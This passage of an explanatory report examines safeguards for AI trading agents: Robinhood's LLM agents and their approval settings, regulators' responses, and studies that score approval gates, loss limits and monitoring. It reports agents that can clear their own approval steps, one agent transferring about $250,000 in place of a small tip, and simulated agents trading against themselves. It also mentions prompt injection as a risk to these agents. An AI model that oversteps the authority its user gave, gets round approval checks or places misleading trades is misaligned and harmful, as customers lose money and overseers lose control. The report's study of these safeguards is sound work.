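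The weaknesses were mostly in testing and in how firms managed their controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. Some firms' simulation tests were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some did not understand well how those algorithms had been developed. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing.

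The FCA required two of the ten firms to formally attest that they would make the necessary improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

The FCA found adequate controls at every firm, which is encouraging, but the sample was small and included only firms whose whole business is automated trading. The FCA also relied mainly on documents, data and meetings, and does not report sending deliberately faulty orders to test the controls. A review of this kind might have missed the fault in Knight's router. The weakness in supplier testing matters most for AI trading, because few firms are likely to build their own large language models.

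### Do AI traders need rules of their own?

RTS 6 and the Market Access Rule are technology-neutral: they apply in the same way whatever kind of system produces an order. Supporters can point out that a $444 billion order is dangerous whether it comes from a person, a simple formula or a language model, and that a hard block checks only the order's size. Neutral rules also don't require a definition of AI, so a firm cannot escape them by describing its model as ordinary statistics.

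In a June 2026 speech, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, argued that the speed of change is another reason to avoid detailed AI rules. "Legislation will never keep up," he said, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026). In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), he called for more attention to competition, collaboration and system-wide risks. But according to Corporate Adviser's *Nikhil Rathi*, he also accepted in the same speech that some areas would still need detailed rules and that responsibility for regulated activities had to remain clear.

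Neutral rules look weakest on testing, because an LLM agent that passes a test once may choose differently the next time. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions, a test of 500 independent decisions has about a 61 percent chance of finding no such mistakes. Over 300,000 decisions, the same agent would make about 300. RTS 6 requires tests but doesn't specify how many times a firm must repeat them or what failure rate is acceptable.

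Order limits also show little about why a system is trading. A system might learn that placing and cancelling small orders moves prices in its favour, even though nobody programmed it to manipulate the market. RTS 6 requires firms to look for manipulation, but the alerts may not come until the next trading day. The FCA found that some firms considered such risks more thoroughly after trades than during testing. In October 2026, Rathi warned that the pace of AI development had magnified the risks of market abuse, volatility and concentration, according to Investment Week's *Risks put on ‘steroids’ by unprecedented pace of tech and AI development* (2026). Limits at one firm do little about concentration, because many firms using similar models could sell at the same time while each stayed within its own limits.

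The case for technology-neutral rules is strongest for checks on individual orders and running totals, where the cause of a mistake doesn't matter, and weaker for testing and model changes. ESMA's briefing roughly follows this division, keeping the five pre-trade controls and adding non-binding guidance on retraining, AI signals and explanations. Regulators could close part of the gap without a separate law on AI trading by requiring firms to repeatedly test any system whose output varies and to state before launch how often it failed.

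## Robinhood's AI trading agents, 2026

In May 2026, the US retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect large language models to their brokerage accounts and have them place real orders. In September, it added its own agent to the app for all of its roughly 29 million customers. In the three accidents, conventional software carried out trades that people had decided on. Robinhood's customers can let a language model choose the trades, and each customer supervises it without a risk department.

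### From a beta to a mass product

The first version, a beta, opened on 27 May and covered only shares. Robinhood (2026) announced that it would later add options, cryptocurrency, futures and event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens. Finder, a comparison site that earns money from featured partners, reports that agents can now trade options and cryptocurrency but not futures or event contracts. They also can't place multi-leg orders, which combine several options in one trade.

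The May version suited people comfortable setting up software, but the built-in version, launched on 29 September, requires no technical knowledge. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer named the agent, chose one of three models made by OpenAI or Anthropic, and could then type instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

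By late September, customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts, according to Roberts. Finder puts the number at about 200,000, or 0.7 percent of Robinhood's customers, with more than $1.6 billion in total trades, an average of about $8,000 per account. Roberts also writes that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but most of these transactions can't have been trades. A week at that rate would produce 210 million trades, so even if the whole $1.6 billion had been traded in that week, the average trade would have been under $8. The financial journalist 卜, in *睡着觉也能炒股？*, calls the transactions "operations", a term that would also cover requests for prices and balances.

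Other brokers introduced similar services at about the same time. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms that let customers connect their own agents, and Finder adds Webull. SoFi launched a tool called Composer on 23 June, according to Finder's *What is agentic trading*. Composer carries out strategies the customer has already reviewed, so fewer decisions are left to a model.

### How an outside agent reaches the market

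A customer's own agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside tools. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes the steps:

1. The customer adds the address of Robinhood's MCP server to an AI program such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok.
2. The customer logs in to Robinhood and authorises the connection.
3. The customer opens a separate agentic account and pays money into it.
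4. The customer tells the agent in plain language what to do.

The server gives the model a set of tools, each for one kind of request. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, written when the product covered only shares, lists ten. Seven look up information such as prices, positions and past orders. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places orders and one cancels them. To buy $200 of Ford shares, an agent might find the ticker symbol, check the price and the available cash, simulate the order and then place it. Robinhood's systems then act as the execution layer.

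The agent can read the positions, balances, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place orders only in the agentic account. The data it reads goes to the AI provider, whose own terms then govern it.

The built-in agent also trades from a separate account, but Robinhood supplies far more of it: the company selects the available models and provides the tools, the interface and the approval setting. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* calls the agent a "first-party experience" that runs on another company's model. The agreement covers employees who tested the agent before its release and does not bind customers, but it explains several parts of the design.

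### When the agent has to ask

In May, Robinhood said that agents would preview orders for customers "when appropriate". According to its overview, a customer can review an order before the agent acts, but an agent told to proceed without approval can trade without confirmation. So whether a person reviews an outside agent's orders could depend on what the customer has told the model.

An instruction to ask first is a weak safeguard because the order may still go out if the model overlooks it. Robinhood lists separate tools for simulating and placing an order, and the list does not make simulation a condition of placing one. Barton and colleagues found a similar weakness in their second fleet, where text instructions often overrode the owners' settings. An approval step that Robinhood enforces on its own servers would not depend on the model following instructions. Finder reports that Robinhood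 is still introducing trade approvals for outside agents and that some customers don't have them yet.

The built-in agent requires approval of each trade by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Roberts describes approval as opt-in, but Robinhood's page is the better authority on its settings. Under the employee terms, the agent presents each trade for confirmation while the setting is on, and may trade without further review once the customer turns it off. Employees tested the agent with real money while the setting was unfinished, and the terms told them not to rely on it.

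### What remains when approval is off

One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock called ROAR every time its price falls by 2 percent or more in a day. The customer probably means one purchase a day, but an agent that checks the price every five minutes could buy at every check while the price is still down that much.

Suppose the account holds $5,000 and ROAR falls 3 percent by 10:00 and stays there. The agent buys $100 of shares at 10:00 and again every five minutes until it runs out of money at 14:05, after 50 purchases. Robinhood sends a push notification after each trade. The customer wanted the first purchase, so the mistake isn't visible until the second notification. A customer who doesn't look at the phone until 11:00 will find 13 purchases worth $1,300. The notifications help the customer notice the mistake, but the agent doesn't wait for approval before making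 the next trade.

The buying stops once the $5,000 in the funded account is spent, whether or not the purchases made sense. The customer still owns the shares, so a further 10 percent fall would cost about $500. Options are riskier because they can expire worthless, sometimes within a day. When Robinhood let its agents trade options, it became easier for a mistake to use up the whole balance. The employee terms also provide for margin accounts, in which customers trade partly with borrowed money and can lose more than they put in.

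Roberts reports that customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. A $100 limit would not stop the ROAR orders, because each is for exactly $100. A limit on the daily total would work better, as would a version of the repeated-execution throttle that EU rules require of professional firms.

| Control | When it acts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each trade | Before the order | An error the customer doesn't notice |
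| Limit on each trade | Before the order | Many small wrong orders |
| Funded account | When the money runs out | Any wrong trade the balance can cover |
| Push notification | After the trade | Further trades before the customer reacts |
| Disconnection | When the customer taps the button | Filled trades and possibly open orders |

Disconnecting an agent may leave its open orders in place. Under the employee terms, disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel orders it has already submitted. If Robinhood treats customers' orders in the same way, anyone who disconnects an agent also has to find and cancel those orders. An outside agent can't do this after it is disconnected, because it no longer has access to the cancellation tool. Despite the one-tap button, Robinhood warns in its risk disclosure that AI strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

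### Speed or convenience

Speed is a weak reason to skip customer approval here, as it was for the crypto agents that Barton and colleagues studied. Most of Robinhood's examples, such as building or rebalancing a portfolio, could wait an hour. If a customer takes ten minutes to approve a $200 purchase and the price rises 0.5 percent meanwhile, the delay costs $1. The agent can also draft the order with a limit price, which prevents a late approval from leading to a purchase at a much higher price.

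Some strategies are more sensitive to delay. Option prices can change a lot in ten minutes, and a trader who buys after sharp falls may miss the rebound. But someone holding their phone can confirm an order in a few seconds, possibly less time than the model took to propose it.

Convenience is the better explanation. Robinhood lists Loops, a feature that will let an agent research and trade continuously or on a schedule, as "coming soon". Roberts quotes the company's description of an overnight strategy that can "look for opportunities while you sleep". With approval on, any trade the agent finds overnight has to wait until the customer wakes up. The employee terms allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute, or 390 times in a regular US trading day, and each run could place several trades. Few people would confirm that many orders by hand, so the feature gives customers a strong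 reason to turn off the default approval requirement.

Tight coupling is therefore a choice here, and customers could keep more of the review with the same convenience. For example, Robinhood could let an agent place small share orders up to a daily total, but require it to ask the customer before placing anything larger or any options trade. Customers would see fewer requests than if they approved every order, and might read them more carefully than Citigroup's trader read the pop-up.

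### Who bears a mistaken trade

Robinhood's disclosures state that the customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders and must make sure the agent is working as intended. Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions, and says it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents. If a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve a dispute, but the announcement does not promise a refund.

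This division is easiest to defend when the customer brings an outside agent, since Robinhood neither chose the model nor wrote its instructions. But the page advertising the built-in agent carries the same disclaimer about third-party agents, even though Robinhood provides most of what surrounds the model. If a bug in one of Robinhood's tools doubled an order, the company could hardly blame the loss on the agent's decision.

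Robinhood also says that hosting an agent is not financial advice. According to Roberts, it compares the agent's suggestions and actions to what a customer might get from the internet or a friend. The comparison fits research better than trading, because a friend who offers a tip doesn't place the order. Roberts adds that it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong. Robinhood's customer agreement has an arbitration clause, so a private arbitrator may decide such disputes before any court does.

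In another case from 2026, an AI agent transferred about $250,000 instead of a small tip. A customer whose agent buys too many shares at the market price can recover most of the money by selling the extra shares, but someone who transfers money to a stranger gets nothing in exchange. Robinhood's trading agents can't transfer cryptocurrency, according to Finder, which rules out one version of this error. The case still shows why a person may want to see the amount before an agent acts, which a confirmation screen would have allowed.

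### FINRA's warnings about agents

Before Robinhood's launch, FINRA had warned that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority that a user meant to give them. The warning appeared in its annual oversight report for 2026 (FINRA, 2025), which added a section on generative AI and came out on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* notes that FINRA advised brokers to track what agents do and work out where they need human oversight.

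In early 2026, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert listed further risks in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, including chains of reasoning that are hard to audit, a lack of specialist knowledge, and poorly designed goals that lead an agent to harm investors or markets. He wrote that brokerage firms were beginning to explore agents, including ones that analyse markets, devise strategies and execute trades. Ruppert was writing about firms' own agents. He created no new duties, but pointed out that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

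FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, was more specific. By then, a quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA suggested detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut agents down and narrow access to systems. It also suggested that agents have no access to systems that handle trading or payments or modify accounts.

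Robinhood's product could not trade if it followed that last suggestion. FINRA's advice seems to be aimed at agents that brokers use in their own business, so it doesn't amount to a ban on customers' agents. The built-in agent is harder to classify because it acts for the customer, but a broker supplies it and connects it to the broker's own trading system. It would help if FINRA clarified which of its suggestions apply to this kind of agent.

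### The House letter and the SEC

On 23 June 2026, House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 similar questions about agentic trading (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The letter carries seven names, but *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) also lists Brittany Pettersen as a signatory.

The letter quotes disclaimers that match Robinhood's but does not name the company. The lawmakers ask whether a broker's legal duties change when a customer uses someone else's agent. These duties include Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. If Robinhood is right that the agent's suggestions are not the broker's recommendations, customers may lose much of that protection. The lawmakers also ask when an AI developer would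 have to register as a broker or investment adviser, since developers have so far worked largely outside securities regulation.

The lawmakers ask whether the SEC has required or recommended approval procedures, transaction logs, or limits on funding, positions and order size. They ask whether it has studied the risk that agents will act on invented facts, social media rumours or instructions that someone has hidden in text the model reads (prompt injection). They also ask whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

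The signatories requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response by 13 August. The signatories belong to the minority party in the House, so they have little power to compel a reply.

In October, the SEC published its examination priorities for the following year. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) mentions conflicts over fees, complex products, "super intelligence threats" and new reviews of brokers under Regulation Best Interest. Examiners could use these reviews to check how a broker supervises agentic accounts, but the priorities do not settle who is liable for an agent's trade. The Market Access Rule's automatic checks still apply, whatever Robinhood's customers have agreed to.

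### The case for the product and the case against

Robinhood says its agents give ordinary investors tools that only hedge funds, banks and trading firms used to have. An agent can watch many shares at once, test a strategy on past prices and rebalance a portfolio that its owner would otherwise neglect. Foster and Sherman accept that AI may help people make faster and better-informed decisions.

Robinhood also has a good safety argument for offering agents access. It says customers elsewhere had to connect agents through workarounds and unofficial interfaces. If people are going to let software trade for them anyway, an official connection with a separate account and a record of every trade is safer than giving an agent the password to all their holdings. But Robinhood could offer that connection and still require customers to approve trades.

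Robinhood's vice president of product management, Abhishek Fatehpuria, said that people who don't use Robinhood are at a disadvantage, according to 卜. There is little reason to believe this yet. The number of accounts and the value of their trades show that customers are interested, but not that they earn more than they would have without an agent. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) argues that most people who actively trade individual shares lose money or underperform. An agent that looks for trades every night could make this problem worse, though one that only rebalances twice a year may avoid it.

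Running costs also take a larger share of small accounts. Robinhood offers the cheapest of its models free until the end of 2026 and charges for the others by use. Its executives expect the cost of most transactions to be negligible, but a customer with $1,000 who spent $5 a month on the model would need a return of 6 percent a year to cover the bill.

Robinhood's incentives are mixed. Trading firms pay it for the right to execute its customers' orders, so more trading generally brings it more revenue. The Information points out that the payments could be lower for agents' orders if agents react to news faster than people do, because trading firms would find those orders harder to profit from. The payments could be higher if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate, which would be good for Robinhood but worse for its customers.

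Roberts and the House letter both warn that many agents could buy or sell the same thing at once. The built-in product offered three models at launch, and the free one is likely to attract a large share of customers, so a fault in it could affect many accounts. For now, the sums are small compared with the US stock market, at $1.6 billion over several months against hundreds of billions of dollars of shares traded every day. The agents' orders could still move the price of a thinly traded share, and Robinhood is better placed than any single customer to notice because it can see the orders from all the accounts together.

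## Tests of the safeguards around AI trading agents

Robinhood is one of several brokers that let language models trade, and each combines approval steps and limits differently. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded the safeguards in 26 systems that connect language models to options trading. Of the 22 that can place orders, 17 don't require any human step. Thirteen can incur losses with no upper bound, including all three systems that require a person to approve every order. Requiring approval or capping order size does not limit how much an options trade can lose.

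### How a $400 risk becomes $9,900

An option gives its buyer the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. The seller receives a payment, called the premium, and must make the trade if the buyer demands it.

In Wang and Saxena's example, an agent expects a share to stay above $100. It sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys a put with a strike of $95, a combination known as a spread. It collects $1 a share more than it pays, or $100 per contract. If the share falls to $50, the agent has to buy 100 shares at $100 but can sell them at $95. It loses $500 on the shares and keeps the $100, so it is down $400, and it would lose no more if the share fell further.

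Now suppose the agent leaves out the put it was supposed to buy, because of a model error, a software fault or misleading information. Its view of the share is the same and the order still brings in a premium, but if the share price falls, the loss can now keep growing until the price reaches zero.

| Share price when the options expire | Result with both puts | Result without the bought put |
|---|---|---|
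| $100 or more | Gain of $100 | Gain of $100 |
| $95 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $400 |
| $80 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $1,900 |
| $50 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $4,900 |
| $0 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $9,900 |

The example keeps the premium at $1 a share in both cases. In practice, the agent would also save the cost of the missing put. If that put cost 50 cents a share, the worst loss would be $9,850.

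A sold call is even riskier. If the seller has neither the shares nor another option to offset it, the call is uncovered and the possible loss is unlimited, because there is no cap on how high a share price can rise. People have made this mistake without AI. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped 18 percent, a fund that had sold uncovered options on it told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe their broker more.

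A limit on order size would not catch the missing put. If the limit is ten contracts, both versions pass, and the faulty order looks smaller because it contains one contract instead of two. A limit on maximum loss applies to the most the whole order could lose at any share price. With a limit of $500, the spread passes at $400 and the single put fails at $9,900. An uncovered call fails at any limit because its possible loss is unlimited.

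This calculation requires only the strikes, the premium and the number of contracts. Wang and Saxena point out that brokers who work out the collateral for each position already have these figures. But the check must also cover each option separately, because if the agent sends the two puts as separate orders, the sale may fill while the purchase does not. Sending them as one combined order avoids this problem.

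### Choosing and scoring the systems

Wang and Saxena began with 765 projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and found 215 in which a language model helps make options trading decisions. Most of these will probably not last, because developers created 129 of them in the two weeks around a single programming contest, whose lead partner was the broker Alpaca.

Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems: all eight broker interfaces they found, both academic systems, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), and nine less popular projects chosen to cover a range of designs. Because they picked those nine by hand, the totals do not show how common each safeguard is among all options-trading agents.

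They checked each system for 18 safeguards and gave full credit only if something outside the language model, such as code or a broker's policy, enforced the safeguard. They gave partial credit if the safeguard was optional, the agent could clear it, or it was only an instruction to the model. To determine what an agent could trade, they assumed the most permissive documented settings and an account with the broker's highest options permission. The count of 13 therefore describes what is possible for a fully approved customer. A customer whose broker has not approved uncovered options could not reach an unbounded loss in this way.

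The scores are based on public documents and published code as of a single date. An undocumented safeguard counts as missing, while a documented one counts as present even if someone has switched it off. One person scored the initial systems, and a language model helped score the 13 added later. No second person scored them independently. This is a weakness because, when Wang and Saxena had a language model rate academic trading agents for an earlier review, its ratings differed from theirs 53 percent of the time. The scores are probably most reliable on plain facts, such as whether a broker requires confirmation, and least reliable where the scorer had to choose between full and partial credit.

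### Few systems limit the loss itself

| Finding | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Scored | 26 |
| Can place orders | 22 |
| Can place orders with no mandatory human step | 17 |
| Require a person to approve every order | 3 |
| Let the model only veto trades that other code proposes | 2 |
| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 of the 22 |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before the trade | 4 of the 22 |

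Ten of the 17 systems have no approval step or other gate. The other seven have one, but the agent can clear it itself, it is off by default, or a documented setting removes it. In one open-source project for Charles Schwab accounts, a person approves orders through a chat service, but a startup option turns this off.

The figure of ten systems with a pre-trade limit is generous because the scoring rules count mandatory human confirmation as one. Three of the ten appear to qualify only for that reason, which leaves about seven with a limit that works without human attention.

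Only four systems calculate and enforce a maximum loss. Two belong to Alpaca and Robinhood, which probably qualify because they do not allow uncovered options. The other two are small open-source projects, which had zero and three stars on GitHub. They have eight safeguards each, the most of any system in the study. No broker interface enforces more than three of the 18 safeguards outside the model. Lumibot, a trading platform with 2,086 stars, enforces none, although it has partial versions of 17.

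One of the two small projects, alpaca-options-agent, reverses the usual roles. Fixed code proposes and checks each trade, and the language model can only decline it. A model error can therefore make the owner miss a good trade but can't create a dangerous one. The project has traded only with simulated money, so its results are weak evidence of how well the design would work in a live account.

### Approval at seven brokers

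Wang and Saxena document very different approval designs. Robinhood lets customers skip approval but does not offer uncovered options. The other seven interfaces worked as follows:

| Broker or exchange | Approval before an order | Uncovered options | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | The customer reviews and submits each order the AI drafts | If the account allows them | Unbounded |
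| TradeStation | The customer approves each order | If the account allows them | Unbounded |
| tastytrade | The agent completes a trial run itself | If the account allows them | Unbounded |
| Public | None | Accepted | Unbounded |
| Webull | None | Accepted | Unbounded |
| OKX, a crypto exchange | None | Accepted | Unbounded |
| Alpaca | None | Rejected | Limited by the cash or shares that back the option |

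At tastytrade, the agent first submits a trial order and receives a token, a short code that it must return with the real order within 60 seconds. The token confirms that the real order matches the trial, which helps catch accidental changes by a program. But the same agent requests and returns the token, so no person has to see the order. If the agent leaves the protective put out of the trial order, the real order will lack it too.

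Webull's software contains limits on order value and quantity, but the code that checks options orders never uses them. Citigroup's limit on daily volume had a similar gap in 2022.

Interactive Brokers and TradeStation have the strictest approval requirements, but potential losses are still unlimited. One reason is that the agent can draft any order the customer's account is allowed to place. At Interactive Brokers, the highest permission level includes uncovered calls, which have no limit on losses. TradeStation says its connection never narrows the account's permissions.

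The other reason is that the mistake is hard to see. A customer who expects a spread sees an order that collects a premium, as a spread would, but is missing one line. A generic request for approval doesn't show that the possible loss has risen from $400 to $9,900. Wang and Saxena conclude that approval limits how often an agent acts, but not how much one order can lose. They did not test customers, so the study doesn't show how many would notice the missing line, though an experienced options trader might well spot it.

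Alpaca requires no approval but limits losses more firmly, because it rejects uncovered options at every permission level. But the ban would not always stop the mistake in the example. If the account holds $10,000 in cash, the agent can sell the $100 put on its own, because the cash covers the shares it might have to buy. The customer could then lose $9,900 instead of $400, though they would not end up in debt to the broker. Adding a limit on each order's maximum loss would help.

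Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers give agents their own options permission, separate from the customer's. US brokers must already review customers' experience and finances before approving them for options trading, but that review doesn't cover the software that will place the orders. Barring agents from selling uncovered options would remove the risk of unbounded loss from six of the eight broker interfaces without changing the agents. Customers could still sell uncovered options themselves.

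When a broker does ask a customer for approval, Wang and Saxena want the request sent through a channel the agent can't use. They also want the approval to apply only to that exact order, and the request to show the maximum loss as calculated by the broker. The customer would then have one number to check, much as Citigroup's trader could have caught the mistaken basket by checking its total.

### Information that no system verifies

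None of the 26 systems verifies where its text comes from or compares its market data with an independent source. Agents read news, social media posts, prices and calculated risk figures, and someone who can influence that material may be able to influence the orders. The resulting order can stay within every size limit, and a customer asked to approve it sees the order but not the material behind it.

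Checking facts would only partly help, because a selection of true statements can also mislead. Wang and Saxena's main argument for limiting the loss on each order is that the limit works whether the agent was deceived or simply wrong. They did not try to manipulate any running system, so the study shows that protections are missing but not how often an attack would succeed. They found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent.

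### What order checks stop, and what they cost

Safeguards can also block legitimate trades. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *TradeGauntlet* by running two of Anthropic's models in a simulated market. Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. Each session represented 12 minutes of trading. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders and the reasons for any rejections, and could then send new orders.

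Nandi and colleagues compared sessions with and without pre-trade controls, which they call gates. In some sessions, the agent had to buy 40 lots (units of the instrument) at low cost. In others, it acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time. One set of gates rejected very large orders, orders at too many different prices and orders that would trade against the agent's own. A stricter set also capped the total size of the agent's open orders on each side of the market. Separate software looked for suspicious patterns after the agent had placed its orders.

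The buying task produced no alerts. As a market maker, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions when it had no gates and no reminder about conduct. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions without gates. The gates stopped all such trades. Trades of this kind can give a false impression of market activity, although nothing suggests that the models intended this.

The stricter gates also cost Sonnet about 15 percent of its two-sided fills, meaning lots it both bought and sold. Most of the 89 rejections had nothing to do with trading against itself:

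| Reason for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| Orders at too many different prices | 63 |
| Order would trade against the agent's own | 16 |
| Total size of open orders too large | 9 |

A broker could probably keep the rule against self-trading and recover much of the lost business by allowing quotes at more prices. Nandi and colleagues did not test that combination.

Without gates, a one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's self-trading from 10 of 30 sessions to 2, with no detectable loss of fills. With the reminder, Haiku filled 2.8 fewer lots per session and showed no detectable improvement in conduct. A developer who tested the reminder on one model could therefore be wrong about its effect on another. The gates blocked self-trades by both models.

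A lack of alerts can also give a false picture of an agent's behavior. The gates reject orders that would trade against the agent's own orders, so these trades never reach the monitoring software. A supervisor who looked only at alerts would not know that Sonnet had attempted 16 such orders. Firms also need to keep records of rejected orders, particularly if they plan to loosen a limit because an agent has behaved well.

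Monitoring can disrupt legitimate trading. Nandi and colleagues trained a statistical detector to recognise suspicious trading, but it flagged 15 of 100 sessions of legitimate trading by a scripted market maker. If every alert had triggered an automatic stop, the market maker would have lost some of its business.

The market in these tests was much simpler than a real one, with a single instrument, no network delays and no competitors that adapted to the agent. About 7 percent of sessions were incomplete because the software could not read one of the model's replies. The loss of 15 percent is therefore an estimate for one model, one task and one group of settings. A broker would have to measure the loss for its own customers.

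### Controls that failed in use

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how a documented safeguard can fail. It covers 2,627 positions that four AI agents opened and closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. The researchers work for Hygentra AI, which runs the agents and wants to sell them to investors and brokers. Most of the positions were simulated at live prices, but the 483 from 21 July onwards involved real orders on Hyperliquid, a crypto trading venue.

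For each trade, a language model chose the asset, the direction, a profit target and a stop-loss (the price at which to close the position to limit the loss). Separate software carried out the orders. Each agent was supposed to hold no more than five positions at once.

One agent exceeded that limit for 28 days in February and March, holding as many as seven positions. Naja and colleagues describe the controls as enforced, but a hard block would have rejected the sixth position, and they do not explain why the software accepted it. Trading was still simulated at the time, so the breach put no money at risk.

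The more serious failure came in August, when the agents were placing real orders. A configuration change during a move to new infrastructure switched off the stop-losses and profit targets from 13 to 25 August. The crypto market had its sharpest rally of the study in that period. With the usual exit rules off, other processes closed 30 positions. Citigroup had lost a control in a similar way in 2021.

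The outage happened to improve the results. Without those 30 trades, one of the three profitable agents would have made a loss. A firm that judged its controls only by profits might have missed the problem. Software could refuse to open new positions whenever the stop-loss function is off.

Naja and colleagues report that 97.5 percent of the total loss fell within the stop-losses set at the start of each trade, which suggests that the stops usually worked. However, the trades were simulated, so they did not face the poor prices that a real order may get in a fast market. When the stop-loss function came back on, the software recorded outdated stops at their original levels, which may have made some losses look smaller than they were. About 89 percent of the records also lack the position size, so it is impossible to tell from them how much money a 1 percent loss represented.

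Hygentra has published the trade records, so others can repeat the calculations. The study also reports that one agent kept to its limits about as well as the others and still lost money. That agent would have lost an average of 0.023 percent per trade even if every stop-loss had worked perfectly.

### Academic designs and stops that many agents share

In their September 2026 review of 15 academic trading agents, Wang and Saxena rated how well each design would anticipate a crash, react to it, contain losses and recover. Twelve designs earned no credit on at least one of the four tasks. Some of the papers described features that were missing from the code. The paper on QuantAgent, for example, describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

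The review also shows that a safeguard for one account can be dangerous when many accounts use it. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents traded the same share, each with a loss limit of 3 percent. When agents had to stop trading at the limit, the share price fell by an average of 3.6 percent after a false news report, compared with about 9.6 percent without controls. When agents instead sold their shares at the limit, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each group of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Stop orders had a similar effect in the last moments before the trading pause on 6 May 2010.

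An automatic halt on the agents' orders after a sudden price fall worked better still, keeping the average fall after the false report to 1.1 percent. But even without a shock, it halted agents based on a Gemini model an average of 2.4 times an hour, because their own trades moved the price enough to trigger it. A less sensitive trigger reduced this to 1.5 halts an hour. Combined with loss limits, that trigger still kept the fall in each simulated shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents in the market.

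## AllPath: one AI trading agent with and without human approval

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) offers some evidence on how well people review what an agent proposes, which Wang and Saxena's scores do not show. The evidence comes from an agent that Zhang has run since August 2026. The paper compares two ways of reviewing changes to the agent's trading rules, rather than its orders. For two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve each change the agent proposed in its nightly review. For the next five weeks, those changes took effect automatically if they passed checks in ordinary code.

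The agent traded with simulated money at live prices through a broker's practice account. It also kept a "shadow" account that copied Zhang's real holdings but never sent an order.

### Trading rules in a file

AllPath keeps each strategy in a text file with four parts: the reason for the position, the trading rules, an authorisation level and a status. An example file for the chipmaker Nvidia includes these rules:

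- buy $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205;
- sell everything if the price falls below $170;
- sell 30 percent of the shares once the profit exceeds 40 percent.

A program called the sentinel compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes during trading hours, without using a language model. When a rule's condition is met, the authorisation level determines whether the sentinel notifies Zhang, puts an order in the approval queue or sends the order immediately. All orders must pass risk limits, including caps on order value and daily trades. Once a rule fires, it can't fire again until Zhang re-arms it, which would have prevented the repeated ROAR purchases in the Robinhood example.

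The language model does its main work after the market closes. It reads a summary of the day, looks into anything unusual and writes a report, with at most 12 rounds of tool use. It cannot place orders in this session, but it can propose a new version of a strategy file. A separate chat model can propose orders and rule changes during the day, and Zhang must approve both.

In the decision layer, a language model therefore helps write the rules overnight, and conventional code applies them the next day. When a rule is fully automatic, decisions become orders as directly as they did in the three accidents.

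### Who checks each action

| Action | Proposed by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Order that needs approval | Sentinel or chat model | Code, then Zhang |
| Order under a fully automatic rule | Sentinel | Code |
| Nightly rule change, first period | Language model | Code, then Zhang |
| Nightly rule change, second period | Language model | Code |
| Rule change from chat | Chat model | Code, then Zhang |
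| Starting or pausing a strategy | Zhang | Zhang, who must confirm twice |
| Changing the order caps | Zhang | Zhang |

The agent also checks its own work in the nightly review, but it can't act on its conclusions except by proposing a change.

Before a rule change takes effect, code checks that the file is still identical to the one the model worked from, that the version number has gone up and that only the reasoning and the rules differ. The last check stops the agent from turning a strategy that needs approval into one that trades automatically, and from switching off monitoring. But if a strategy already trades automatically, the model can change when and how much it buys, limited only by the order caps.

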